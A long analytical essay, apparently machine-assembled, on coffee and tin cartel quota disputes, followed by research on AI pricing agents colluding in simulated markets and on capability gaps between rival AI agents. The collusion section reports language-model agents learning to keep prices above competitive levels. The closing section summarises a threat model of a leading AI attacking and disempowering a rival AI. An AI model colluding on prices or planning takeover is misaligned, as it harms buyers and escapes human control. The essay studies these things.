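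### Why the shares were hard to change

Under the coffee agreement, exporting members shared 1,000 votes and importing members shared another 1,000. A new division of the quotas needed two thirds of the votes in each group (Arnold, 1987, *The International Coffee Agreement*), so members with 334 votes in either group could block it. In June 1986 Brazil had 252 votes and Colombia had 142, so they could block a change together but not alone. The United States had 268 of the importers' votes and needed 66 more to block a change.

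An exporter's votes depended mainly on its recent sales to importing members, and its quota limited those sales. A country that outgrew its quota gained no votes by selling the surplus to non-members. Indonesia sold 2.6 million bags of coffee, about half its exports, to non-members in 1984/85, and it had only 45 votes in 1986.

The original shares came out of hard bargaining. According to *International Coffee Agreement, 1968* (Singh, 1968), negotiators started from each country's recent exportable output and cut it by a percentage that rose with the country's size, up to 12 per cent for large producers and 30 per cent for Brazil. They then made so many exceptions that only Colombia's quota followed the formula.

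Many exporters were unhappy with the result, and the agreement provided for a review in 1965. Brazil and Colombia refused to revise the quotas unless the others accepted firm limits on production. Most of the others feared that such limits would also follow historical shares, and the review failed. The Council, the agreement's governing body, instead gave many of the dissatisfied countries temporary permission to export more. Singh judged that this had virtually the same effect as revising the quotas.

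Brazil and Colombia could accept a deadlock in 1965 because the old quotas stayed in force until members agreed on new ones. In the 1980s, quotas lapsed when members failed to agree on new ones, which made a blocking vote much less useful to the countries that benefited from the existing quotas.

### The suspension of 1973 and the return of quotas

Coffee quotas lapsed in December 1972 and did not return until 1980. Division of the market was only one of the disputes behind the suspension. The dollar had lost value, and exporters wanted to raise the target price by four cents a pound to compensate. European importers offered two cents, but the United States refused any increase. It also resented Brazil and other large producers for exporting less than their quotas allowed. The established Latin American exporters and the newer African ones disagreed over market shares, and rising prices gave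 them less reason to compromise.

The 1976 coffee agreement included a formula for revising the quota shares. At least 70 per cent of the main exporters' quota would follow fixed shares, and the rest would depend on how much coffee each country held in stock. But according to Pieterse and Silvis, members never applied the formula and kept bargaining over the shares.

The formula would probably have suited some growers badly. Montero-Mora and Badia-Miró point out in *Mild arabica coffee trade at a time of market regulation* that Central American countries exported washed arabica, which keeps for only six to eight months, while unwashed kinds keep for years. A country that could not store its coffee for long would have found it harder to earn a larger share by building up stocks.

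A frost in 1975 destroyed or badly damaged about half of Brazil's coffee trees and kept prices high for several years. When quotas returned in 1980, members based each exporter's share on its best performance in either 1968–72 or 1976–78. Agreement was easier than usual because other exporters could take up quota that Angola and Brazil were unable to use. Civil war prevented Angola from filling its quota, and Brazil, still rebuilding its stocks, gave up part of its own.

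### Which exporters outgrew their quotas?

High prices in the late 1970s encouraged farmers to plant more coffee, but the trees took several years to bear fruit, so much of the new coffee reached the market after quotas had returned. Growers of "other milds", the official name for washed arabica from Central America, Mexico and several other countries, had the strongest complaint. The table compares their share with those of Brazil, Colombia and the African and Asian countries that mainly grow robusta, a cheaper kind of coffee. It uses Arnold's figures for each country, and the robusta quotas leave out some small exporters.

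| Percentage of the total | Exports, 1978/79 (no quotas) | Quota, 1980/81 | Quota, 1983/84 | Exports, 1984/85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 21.6 | 24.9 | 28.5 | 26.6 |
| Colombia | 18.2 | 16.7 | 15.1 | 14.0 |
| Other milds | 26.8 | 24.9 | 21.6 | 25.4 |
| Robusta growers | 25.4 | 23.0 | 23.5 | 25.5 |

Quota shares moved in the early 1980s, mostly back towards Brazil as it recovered from the frost, but barely changed after 1982. Producers of other milds had a larger share of exports than of the quota because they sold so much to non-members. In 1984/85 they sold them 4.9 million bags, or 43 per cent of all sales to non-members. Exports in 1978/79 are a poor guide to what these countries would have sold in a free market, because Brazil was still short of coffee that year.

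Brazil's share of the world's coffee production fell from about 85 per cent in 1906 to a third in 1984/85, partly because it held back coffee for decades to support the price while competitors planted more.

Costa Rica's quota stayed at 950,000 bags under the first two agreements, even though its farmers expanded production. Under the 1983 agreement, its quota was about 1.2 million bags, and it sold a similar amount to non-members at a discount.

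In mid-1984 non-members paid about half as much for coffee as members did. If members paid $1.34 a pound, an extra 100,000 bags of quota was worth about $9 million a year to a country that would otherwise have sold that coffee to non-members.

Demand was also moving towards better coffee. Americans spent about $675 million on gourmet coffee in 1989, up from $210 million six years earlier, according to Foli's *International Coffee Agreements and the Elusive Goal of Price Stability* (1995). American importers complained that the quotas kept them from buying enough of the beans their customers wanted.

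### How the quotas ended

A drought in Brazil pushed coffee prices up so far that quotas lapsed in February 1986. Prices soon fell low enough for quotas to return, but members could not agree on how to divide them. That September, seven exporters asked for larger shares. Importers had usually left the division to the producers, but this time they sided with the seven and argued that quotas should reflect how much coffee each country had available.

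The other milds producers made a similar demand, which Colombia accepted and Brazil refused. After the drought Brazil could not fill even its existing quota, so a smaller one would have barely affected its exports that year. But a lower share could have lasted, much as a lower baseline does in OPEC. Lower sales to importing members would also have reduced Brazil's votes and made the next cut harder to resist. This risk resembles the commitment problem described earlier.

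Quotas returned in 1987, but the dispute continued. In 1989 Brazil, Colombia and the European Economic Community proposed extending the agreement and redistributing quotas. The producers of other milds wanted larger quotas for high-quality coffee before they agreed to an extension. Neither proposal won enough votes, and the Council suspended quotas on 4 July.

A majority was difficult to reach, judging by the distribution of votes in 1986, the latest available. Brazil and Colombia had enough votes to block the other milds' proposal. The other milds had about 215 votes and could not have blocked the rival proposal alone. The Community's members had 477 of the importers' votes, 190 short of two thirds, so their proposal would have failed if the United States and a few smaller importers had opposed it.

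Quotas would now end without a new decision, so Brazil could no longer keep its share just by blocking a revision. It had to win support for restoring quotas from countries that wanted to change them. The two-thirds rule, which had protected the old shares in 1965, made it harder to save any quotas in 1989.

Brazil, Colombia and Mexico quickly sold large quantities of coffee. The New York price of Brazilian arabica fell from $1.15 a pound in June to 78 cents in July and averaged about 70 cents over the next four years. Brazil exported 20.4 million bags in 1992, up from 17.2 million in 1989, but its earnings from raw coffee were the lowest since 1976.

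Some growers of other milds may still have had reason to prefer a free market. Montero-Mora and Badia-Miró estimated how the agreement affected exports after allowing for production, distance and the importing country's income. Costa Rica exported less than expected under all four versions of the agreement, while Colombia exported more for most of the period. But they measured exports in tonnes, and a country can export more coffee and still earn less if the price collapses. Mexico's coffee earnings fell by a quarter between 1991 and 1992, although its production hardly changed.

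### Was the quota dispute decisive?

Importers also objected to cheap sales to non-members, which grew from about 9 per cent of exports in 1976/77 to 16.5 per cent in 1984/85. American officials estimated that the discounts were worth about $110 million a year to the Soviet bloc. Traders also smuggled some of the coffee back into member countries. On the eve of the final talks, the Los Angeles Times' *Talks Try to Save Coffee Prices Pact* reported that Brazil and the United States disagreed mainly over how to stop this dumping.

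Rigid quotas contributed to the dumping, because countries that outgrew their quotas had few other outlets. But redistributing the quotas would not have ended it. Returning Brazil to its 1980/81 share would have freed about 2 million bags a year for other exporters, when all exporters, including Brazil, were selling 11.4 million to non-members. Brazil might also have sold some of its displaced coffee to non-members. Preventing discounts required limiting exports to every country or producing less.

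American support was also weakening. The United States had joined in the 1960s largely because it feared that falling coffee prices would help communism spread in Latin America. The fading of that fear may explain why the agreement was hard to revive, but it explains the collapse less well, because quotas ended four months before the Berlin Wall opened. By 1988 American coffee importers already opposed a new agreement unless it dealt with the discounts and the fixed pattern of supply.

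The attempt to revive the coffee agreement in 1993 is the best evidence on how much the quota dispute mattered. The talks failed even though Brazil had accepted separate quota adjustments for different kinds of coffee and negotiators had agreed in principle to "universal quotas", which would cover sales to non-members. The Los Angeles Times' *Grounds for a Price War* reported that one remaining disagreement was whether to review the new system after one year, as Brazil wanted, or three, as importers preferred. A Brazilian exporter said the United States was taking part mainly as a favour to Colombia, in return for its help against cocaine trafficking.

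The United States announced in September 1993 that it was leaving the coffee organisation because the agreement lacked support at home. Brazil's concession might have saved the quotas in 1989, when importers were more willing to negotiate, but by 1993 it was not enough. The quota dispute was therefore probably a major cause of the collapse, but weak support from importers better explains why quotas never returned.

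### How the tin agreement worked

The first International Tin Agreement took effect in 1956, and five more followed. The governing body, the International Tin Council, gave 1,000 votes to producing countries as a group and 1,000 to consuming countries, and its most important decisions needed two thirds of each group's votes. The Council tried to keep the price within a range by buying tin for a buffer stock and selling tin from it, rather than relying mainly on quotas.

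The stock's manager had to buy tin when the price reached the bottom of the range and sell when it reached the top. If purchases could not hold the price up, the Council could also limit members' exports. Rogers (1990), in *The International Tin Market and Public Policy*, explains that setting the range too high was more dangerous than setting it too low. If the range was too high while prices were falling, the manager would run out of cash and be left with tin that was losing value, whereas a range that was too low while prices were rising would use up the manager's tin but could bring in a profit.

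In the 1970s, costs at the most expensive tin mines were about three times those at the cheapest. Rogers argues that the Council's high prices kept expensive mines open and gave their owners less reason to cut costs. High prices also encouraged manufacturers to use less tin or replace it. World consumption barely grew, from about 174,000 tonnes in 1970 to 175,000 in 1980.

### Brazil's tin mines and the burden on members

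Brazil had some of the lowest-cost tin mines in the world and never joined the agreement. Its output rose from 6,645 tonnes in 1979 to 44,000 in 1988 (Mallory 1990, *Conduct Unbecoming*), and it overtook Malaysia and Indonesia as the largest producer. The 1988 figure overstates the pressure on the agreement before the 1985 default because it includes three years of later growth.

Brazil could benefit from the members' high price without limiting its own exports, like small firms that stay outside a cartel. Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and the other producing members had to make the cuts, and in 1982 the Council reduced their exports by 15 per cent. Such a cut would remove 13.5 per cent of world supply if members produced 90 per cent of the world's tin, as they did when the first agreement began, but only 9 per cent if they produced 60 per cent.

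Like Brazil, the United States was an outside source of tin. It sold almost 184,000 tonnes from its strategic stockpile between 1962 and 1989, more than a year's world production. Bolivia, a high-cost producer, stayed out of the sixth agreement, which took effect in 1982. So did the United States, which had joined the fifth.

### Buying tin with borrowed money

Between 1978 and 1983, the world produced about 110,000 tonnes more tin than it used, even with export controls. The sixth agreement capped the buffer stock at 62,823 tonnes, and the stock began with plenty of tin but little cash. The Council could have let the price fall, but the buffer stock manager borrowed instead.

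According to Rogers, banks would lend 70 to 75 per cent of the value of tin that the manager pledged as security. The manager used each loan to buy more tin, which could then secure another loan. At 75 per cent, tin worth £10 million could support up to £30 million of further purchases. If the manager borrowed that much, a 25 per cent fall in the price would leave all the tin worth only as much as the debt.

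The manager also made forward deals, which are agreements to trade tin at a later date. In some, a dealer bought tin and kept it off the market. Because the dealer still owned the tin, it did not count towards the Council's limit. These purchases delayed the fall in price and increased the eventual losses.

The Council stopped buying tin on 24 October 1985, with liabilities of about £900 million. Mallory finds that exchange rate changes finally made it insolvent, but that regulators had known of its financial problems for at least 18 months. The member governments refused to pay its debts. The price of tin collapsed, and tens of thousands of miners lost their jobs.

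The tin agreement ended in a sudden default because the Council had borrowed. It needed to borrow mainly because the price was set too high, demand was weak and tin was coming from outside the agreement. Unequal costs contributed mostly by allowing Brazil to expand at prices that higher-cost mines needed to survive. There is little evidence that a quarrel among the members over shares caused the default.

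Events after the collapse support this explanation. Seven producing countries, including Malaysia, Indonesia and Bolivia, tried to limit exports through their own association. *World Tin Producers Battle Glut*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reports that Brazil and China, which together produced about 40 per cent of the world's tin, were still outside the association after the crash. Thoburn, in *The tin industry since the collapse of the International Tin Agreement*, concludes that sales from these two countries did much to make its controls ineffective. This suggests that outside supply would have undermined the old agreement even if its manager had never borrowed.

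### Brazil's two roles

Brazil was losing strength in coffee and gaining it in tin. In coffee, the countries that wanted a larger share were members of the agreement, so other members could satisfy them by giving up quota. Members had a formula for this from 1976, and two proposals for redistributing the quotas in 1989. But Brazil could block a change with Colombia's help, and importers could refuse to support any agreement that kept the old distribution.

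Brazil did not belong to the tin agreement, so it had no vote in the Tin Council and could keep expanding production without the members' permission. To restrain it with a quota, the members would first have had to persuade it to join. A quota equal to Brazil's 1979 output would have been less than a sixth of what it mined in 1988, so an offer based on past production would have had little appeal. A larger quota would have required deeper cuts from Malaysia and the other members, or a lower price that closed some of their mines.

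## Do AI pricing agents collude less when they are unequal?

Researchers test whether AI systems collude by letting them set prices in simulated markets. In each round, every agent chooses a price, then sees its own sales and profit and usually its rivals' prices. Most of these experiments don't let the agents communicate. Researchers often measure collusion by how far prices settle above the level sellers would choose if they competed for only one round. Some differences between agents lower prices and others don't, but few experiments separate the effect of inequality from other changes.

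The best-known early work used Q-learning, in which a program estimates the long-run value of each price by trial and error. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that two such programs can learn to charge high prices, punish a price cut and then return to the high price. Keppo, Li and colleagues, who ran similar experiments with language models, report in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2025) that the Q-learning result held up when costs or demand differed between sellers.

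### Differences in patience, data and size

Keppo and colleagues start from the condition in the first section, δ ≥ (d − a) / (d − p), which both sellers must meet, so one impatient seller is enough to prevent collusion. If a seller notices its rival's price cut only with probability ρ, the rival's condition becomes

δ ≥ (d − a) / (d − a + ρ(a − p)).

In the two-firm benchmark, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.67 if half of all price cuts go unnoticed.

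The agents in the experiment ran on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open language model. Each unit cost $1 to make. The competitive price was $1.47 and the price that maximised joint profit was $1.92, but the agents did not have the demand formula. The prompts gave patient agents a discount factor of 0.95 and myopic agents a discount factor of 0. In the test of unequal data, only one agent saw its rival's past prices.

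Each pair played ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds. A run ended early if the two prices stayed within 5 per cent of each other for 100 rounds. The "share of gain" column shows profits calculated from the average price using the demand formula, on a scale where 0 per cent is the competitive level and 100 per cent is the monopoly level.

| Pair | Average price | Rise above competitive price | Share of gain | Rounds to converge |
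|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | $1.80 | 22% | 91% | 195 |
| Patient and myopic | $1.62 | 10% | 49% | 141 |
| More and less data | $1.58 | 7% | 36% | 151 |
| 32 and 14 billion parameters, both patient | $1.78 | 21% | 87% | 458 |
| Patient agent and trained Q-learning program | $1.51 | 2% | – | Never |
| The same, with the program still learning | $1.58 | 8% | – | Never |
| Two myopic agents | $1.47 | 0% | 0% | 159 |

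The two Q-learning rows use the lower of the two prices in the last round. The Q-learning programs had trained against each other, and they played the language model for only a thousand rounds, while Q-learning often needs hundreds of thousands. They may therefore have failed to collude with it more because they had too little time to learn than because the two kinds of program are incompatible.

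The pair of different-sized models reached almost the same price as two equal models but took more than twice as long. In one run, the larger model kept its price near $1.82 for most of the first 344 rounds, while the smaller one experimented more and gradually moved towards that price. Keppo and colleagues call this a leader-follower pattern. Once the smaller model had settled at about $1.80, the larger one cut its price to $1.75, which would earn it nearly 15 per cent more than its rival.

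Keppo and colleagues did not test two of the smaller models together, so the delay may be due to the smaller model's weakness rather than the difference in size. The larger model may have been more capable, but it had no cost advantage and could not expect to gain more from competition than the smaller one, so it was not stronger in a way that would affect how a cartel divides its gains.

The experiments also varied the number of equally patient agents. Three agents raised the price to $2.00, four to $1.63 and five to $1.51. Keppo and colleagues report these as rises of 36, 11 and 3 per cent, but they compare every price with the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls as sellers are added, so the correct rises are about 46, 23 and 15 per cent.

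### Was the difference in patience to blame?

The patient and myopic pair had a lower average discount factor as well as a wider spread, so its lower price does not necessarily contradict the earlier result that only average patience matters when market shares are flexible. The average fell from 0.95 to 0.475, and there was no comparison pair in which both agents had 0.475. In theory, two such agents could have held even the monopoly price, because the threshold discount factor in this market is about 0.39 if undercutting leads to permanent competition.

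Market shares were also much less flexible than in the theory, because an agent could give up customers only by charging more than its rival. At a price of about $1.80, the 5 per cent convergence rule allowed a split of at most 59 to 41. Even flexible shares would not have helped, because in the benchmark market a firm with a discount factor of zero needs all the customers. A fairer test would use agents with discount factors of 0.95 and 0.4 that could divide the buyers as they liked.

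Some of the 10 per cent rise may not be collusion. Suppose the myopic agent always chooses the most profitable response to its rival's last price. The patient agent then earns the most by charging about $1.63, and the myopic agent responds with $1.54. The average of these prices is 8 per cent above the competitive price, although neither agent has threatened or promised anything.

Keppo and colleagues repeated the main comparisons five times each with GPT-5-mini, a model from OpenAI. Two patient agents raised the price by 57 per cent, a patient and a myopic agent by 36 per cent, and a pair with unequal data by 42 per cent. Keppo and colleagues conclude that inequality again weakened collusion. But if the aim of a cartel is profit, the unequal pairs did much better, because the equal pair's average price of $2.31 was far above the monopoly price and drove many buyers away. At the average prices,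 the equal pair would capture only about 14 per cent of the possible gain from collusion, compared with 96 per cent for the pair with unequal patience and 83 per cent for the pair with unequal data.

Other work on unequal information also gives mixed results. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) found that learning programs with a discount factor of 0.96 earned 4.2 per cent less when only one of them could see changes in demand. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues paired an agent that saw every past price with one that saw only summaries of its own results. The better-informed agent kept returning to a high price, and its rival undercut it and took 71 per cent of the profit late in the run. The market price averaged 0.26, well above the competitive level of about 0.11. This was a single run, so it shows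 only that a less-informed agent is not always at a disadvantage.

### Mixing different models

Language models differ greatly in how much they collude with copies of themselves. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine models in markets where all the sellers used the same model and had equal costs. The table gives the average share of the possible gain from collusion that the sellers captured. A negative figure means they earned less than they would under competition.

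| Model | Two sellers | Three sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 36% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 19% |
| Mistral 7B | 18% | 10% |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −30% | −55% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | −82% | −68% |
| Gemma 9B | −89% | Not tested |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | −113% | −59% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −220% | −157% |

The three proprietary models, at the top of the table, earned the most. Llama's figure with two sellers is so low that its agents must have sold below cost on average.

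Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested inexpensive versions of Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek in markets with four sellers, some using a single model and others a mix. Each combination played 20 runs of 200 rounds. Sellers captured on average 40 per cent of the possible gain in single-model markets and 31 per cent in mixed markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The combination of agents mattered more. Two Gemini and two Claude agents captured 92 per cent, more than either model did alone. One agent of each kind captured only 2 per cent. Prices became stable in only 11 of 100 runs that included GPT, compared with 102 of 120 without it. Most of the results for individual combinations are uncertain because they are not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

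Lee found a clearer pattern in how the agents divided the profit. Gemini always opened at $3.00, the highest average opening price of the four agents, and tended to keep the market price high. But it earned less than Claude or DeepSeek when paired with them. Against DeepSeek, Gemini charged $1.85 on average while DeepSeek charged $1.79, and after the early rounds Gemini answered a new undercut with its own price cut only about a fifth of the time. In the mixed-size pair in Keppo and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the supposed leader undercut its follower. Leading on price therefore does not reliably show which agent is stronger.

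Lee concludes that the tendency to collude is a property of the model, but results for Claude Haiku 4.5 cast doubt on this. It captured 79 per cent of the possible gain with four sellers in Lee's experiment, but only 19 per cent with three in Lee and Park's. The experiments also used different prompts, and Lee measured only the last 50 rounds while Lee and Park averaged over whole runs. *Institutional AI* (2026) also compared same-model and mixed pairs, in a market where sellers chose quantities and had unequal costs. According to Lee, the mixed pairs colluded about as much as the same-model pairs.

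### Unequal costs and sizes

Unequal costs more closely resemble the problem real cartels face, because they change what each member could earn without an agreement. Martin, Normann and colleagues (2025), in *The Spoils of Algorithmic Collusion*, studied pairs of Q-learning programs that chose quantities. They started both firms at a unit cost of 19 and widened the gap in six steps, until one firm's cost was 1 and the other's was 37, running 1,000 simulations at each step.

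At every step the programs produced less than competing firms would, which kept the price up. They never negotiated, but they divided the profits much as a bargain might, roughly in proportion to what each firm could expect without an agreement.

Martin and colleagues conclude that unequal markets are relatively more collusive, because output was above the monopoly level when costs were similar and below it when they were very different. Measured by profit, however, markets with equal costs were more collusive. With equal costs, the firms together earned about 1,275, or 85 per cent of the way from competitive profit to monopoly profit. With the most unequal costs, they earned about 1,800, the same as under competition. Buyers still paid more than under competition, but the pair did not benefit because the high-cost firm produced too much of the output and the firms could not make side payments.

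In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) used GPT-4 to run five firms with different costs and initial market shares of 35, 25, 20, 15 and 5 per cent. In three runs, the average price was 12 to 32 per cent above the competitive level. The four larger firms held back output while the smallest produced more than it would under competition, and its profit more than doubled. It benefited from the others' restraint, much like a small firm that stays outside a cartel. The experiment did not include a market of five equal firms for comparison, so it does not show whether inequality raised or lowered the price.

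Deshpande and Jacobson then replaced the two largest firms' agents with programs that always chose the most profitable response to the previous round. The price fell almost to the competitive level, so collusion in this market had depended on the largest firms passing up short-term profit.

### An experiment in which one agent improves

All of these experiments fix each agent's costs, data and underlying model before a run begins, and none lets the agents negotiate over shares. The language models' goals come from their prompts, which are an imperfect substitute for a firm's real discount factor. Two myopic GPT-5-mini agents charged about $1.05, far below the price that would maximise their immediate profit, and a simple instruction not to collude lowered two patient agents' prices to the same level.

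A test of shifting strength could start with two patient agents in Keppo and colleagues' market, each with a unit cost of $1. Once their prices had settled at about $1.80, researchers would cut one agent's cost. At a cost of $0.50, that agent would still earn more at the old price than under competition. If its cost fell below about $0.14, it would earn more under competition, so a cut to $0.10 would test whether the agents can reach a new agreement when the old one no longer suits one of them.

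The researchers would also need runs in which costs were unequal from the start, to separate the effect of change from that of inequality, and runs in which both agents' costs fell. In some runs, the researchers would announce the cost cut 100 rounds ahead. If collusion then broke down before the cut, the likely cause would be that the agents expected not to agree on new terms. Letting some pairs exchange messages and payments would show whether bargaining could save the agreement. Profit would be a better measure than price, because the cost cut changes both the competitive price and the monopoly price.

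A second version could leave costs unchanged and replace one 14-billion-parameter agent with the 32-billion-parameter model midway, keeping the record of past prices. This would directly test a change in capability, but it would show little about how the agents divide the gains unless the better model could also earn more when the agents competed.

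## Will the capabilities of rival AI agents diverge or converge?

An AI agent's strength can mean how well its model scores on tests, what resources it controls, or what it would get if an agreement with other agents failed. Test scores are the easiest to measure, but only the last of these, called the disagreement point, directly determines how much the agent can demand.

Suppose two agents can earn 20 together, but alone the first would earn 10 and the second 4. If they split the surplus of 6 equally, as the Nash bargaining solution does when side payments are possible, they get 13 and 7. An upgrade that let each earn 2 more alone would raise both agents' test scores but leave the division at 13 and 7. If only the first agent got the upgrade, the division would move to 14 and 6.

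A high score also means little if an agent can lose access to its model. Anthropic once suspended all access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and later restored it. An agent that depended on either model would have lost most of its strength during the suspension, while a lower-scoring agent with its own hardware could have kept working.

### The gap in November 2026

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many tests into a single scale. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, scored 174. The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The record has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a five-point lead equals about four months of progress. But by 17 November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and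 GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, listed the two together at the top of the index that day.

Short leads are normal. In Epoch AI's list of record holders, the lead changed hands five times among OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic from September 2024 to June 2026. Google DeepMind held it for 16 days in spring 2025 and for 23 days at the end of that year. Each new leader was ahead by less than three points, which is often within the margin of error. When Claude Fable 5 took the record in June 2026, the 90 per cent interval for its score ran from 159 to 166, which included the previous record of 161.7.

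The ranking also depends on the test. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra behind Fable 5.2. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, but reports that it is weak at software engineering. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, similarly scored a record 170 in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 in software engineering, according to Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. A top score also does not guarantee useful work. Hong tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

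Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that they had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and 8 points since January; its earlier estimate was three months and 7 points. The lag in months does not convert directly into the gap in points, since 8 points would take nearly seven months at 14 points a year. In cybersecurity the lag was six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The UK's AI Security Institute had put it at four to seven months in August, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) described the gap as closing. Chinese models, many of them open-weight, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI.

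A trailing model can still do a lot of damage. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, without human help. It derived the attacks from security fixes that had not yet reached users. An agent with that ability might have a strong disagreement point despite its lower score.

### What closes the gaps

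One way to catch up is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

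It is unclear how much distillation contributes. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. A lag of several months is consistent with both views, because a company must wait for a model's release whether it distils the model or only learns from published research. Developers can make distillation harder. Anthropic built a safeguard against it into Claude Fable 5 and does not publish how the safeguard works, as the software engineer Addy Osmani notes.

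New methods spread quickly from the developer that invents them to its rivals. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, which outscored OpenAI's o1-preview on Epoch AI's index. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the overall record in March 2025. Better chips can spread in a similar way if chipmakers sell them to every developer that can pay.

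Open models may also be catching up faster than before. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, finds that they did not match GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI already offered in mid-2023, until July 2024. DeepSeek V3 matched GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o's release.

Many agents will have no capability gap because they run the same model. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion AI agents in the near future, assuming they run on cheap models. If two agents share a model, an upgrade reaches both at once, and any difference in strength must come from their money, tools, data or permissions.

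Falling prices help poorer agents match the performance of models that were recently the best. According to Artificial Analysis, the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol performs about as well as GPT-6 Astra at roughly 15 per cent of the cost per task. But a richer agent can use the same savings to run six or seven times as many tasks, so agents with equal scores can still have very unequal resources.

### What widens the gaps

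AI now does part of the work of improving AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of coding tasks for the systems that run finished models.

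OpenAI reported in September 2026 that it was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It also warned that bottlenecks would probably keep overall progress slower than its measures suggested. If agents did half of all research work ten times as fast and people did the rest at their old speed, research overall would be only 1.8 times as fast.

Faster research widens a gap only if the leader benefits more than its rivals. A company that sells access to its best model also gives competitors a tool for their own research, within whatever limits it sets. If it keeps the model to itself, only its own researchers benefit.

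Linford (2026) reports in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* that Anthropic put Fable 5.2 on general sale but kept Mythos 5.2, a version without the same safeguards, for vetted groups. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* says that outsiders could not test the earlier Mythos 5 because it was also restricted, and that safeguards made Fable 5 hand about 8 per cent of the tasks in one set of tests to a weaker model. Public scores may therefore understate what a company's own agents can do, though in this case the difference may come more from the safeguards than from underlying ability.

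Access to chips is much less equal than test scores. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. The capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that growth continues and the two countries' shares stay the same, the United States will still add about seven times as much as China, but the absolute gap between their additions will also grow 2.5-fold a year. Smuggling reduces the imbalance a little. Stewart cites trade data suggesting that $3 billion of chips reached China through Malaysia. These national figures don't show differences among the American companies, which are the ones that have been trading the lead.

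### Does a lead compound?

The capability gap between two AI projects can grow even if one stays the same number of months ahead. In a 2014 example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an AI takes nine months to get from human level to a crossover point, after which it improves much faster, and three more months to become strongly superintelligent. If one project reaches human level six months before its nearest rival, it reaches strong superintelligence three months before the rival gets to the crossover point.

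Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem*, asked whether such a lead would leave a single superintelligent AI in control or several. In their basic model, the leader plans an attack that would permanently disempower its rival, and the rival prepares a defence. The leader wins if

attack time < lag time + defence time,

where the lag time is how far the rival's development runs behind. With a lag of 15 days, a defence time of 3 and an attack time of 30, the rival is ready well before the attack. With a lag of 60 days and an attack time of 6, it has no chance. The speed and shape of the agents' growth drop out, because an attack on an undefended rival always works and an attack on a defended one never does.

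Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give provisional reasons to expect the leader to win. One is that hacking favours the attacker when both sides invest little. If each side finds one flaw in the defender's software, they will probably find different ones, so the attacker's flaw stays unpatched. But leads among the top developers have been short. If the leader had a 16-day lead and defence took 3 days, it would have to complete its attack in under 19 days.

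The model also assumes that the agents do not bargain. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend this assumption with Fearon's argument about commitment, which holds that the weaker agent gains nothing from a concession if the leader would still profit from attacking afterwards. They accept that the leader might keep an agreement if trade with its rival were valuable enough.

They also argue that the leader's chance of winning will stay constant or rise as long as capability grows at least linearly. That is true if the chance depends on the difference between the agents' capabilities, but can be false if it depends on their ratio. The table shows a leader and a follower six months behind under three kinds of growth.

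| Capability after t months | At 12 months | At 24 months | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: t | 12 and 6 | 24 and 18 | Falls from 2 to 1.33 | Stays at 6 |
| Doubles every six months | 4 and 2 | 16 and 8 | Stays at 2 | Rises from 2 to 8 |
| Accelerating: 30 / (30 − t) | 1.67 and 1.25 | 5 and 2.5 | Rises from 1.33 to 2 | Rises from 0.42 to 2.5 |

Bostrom's example belongs in the last row. We cannot use Epoch AI's index to determine which row fits real models, because a gap in points does not convert to a ratio such as two to one.

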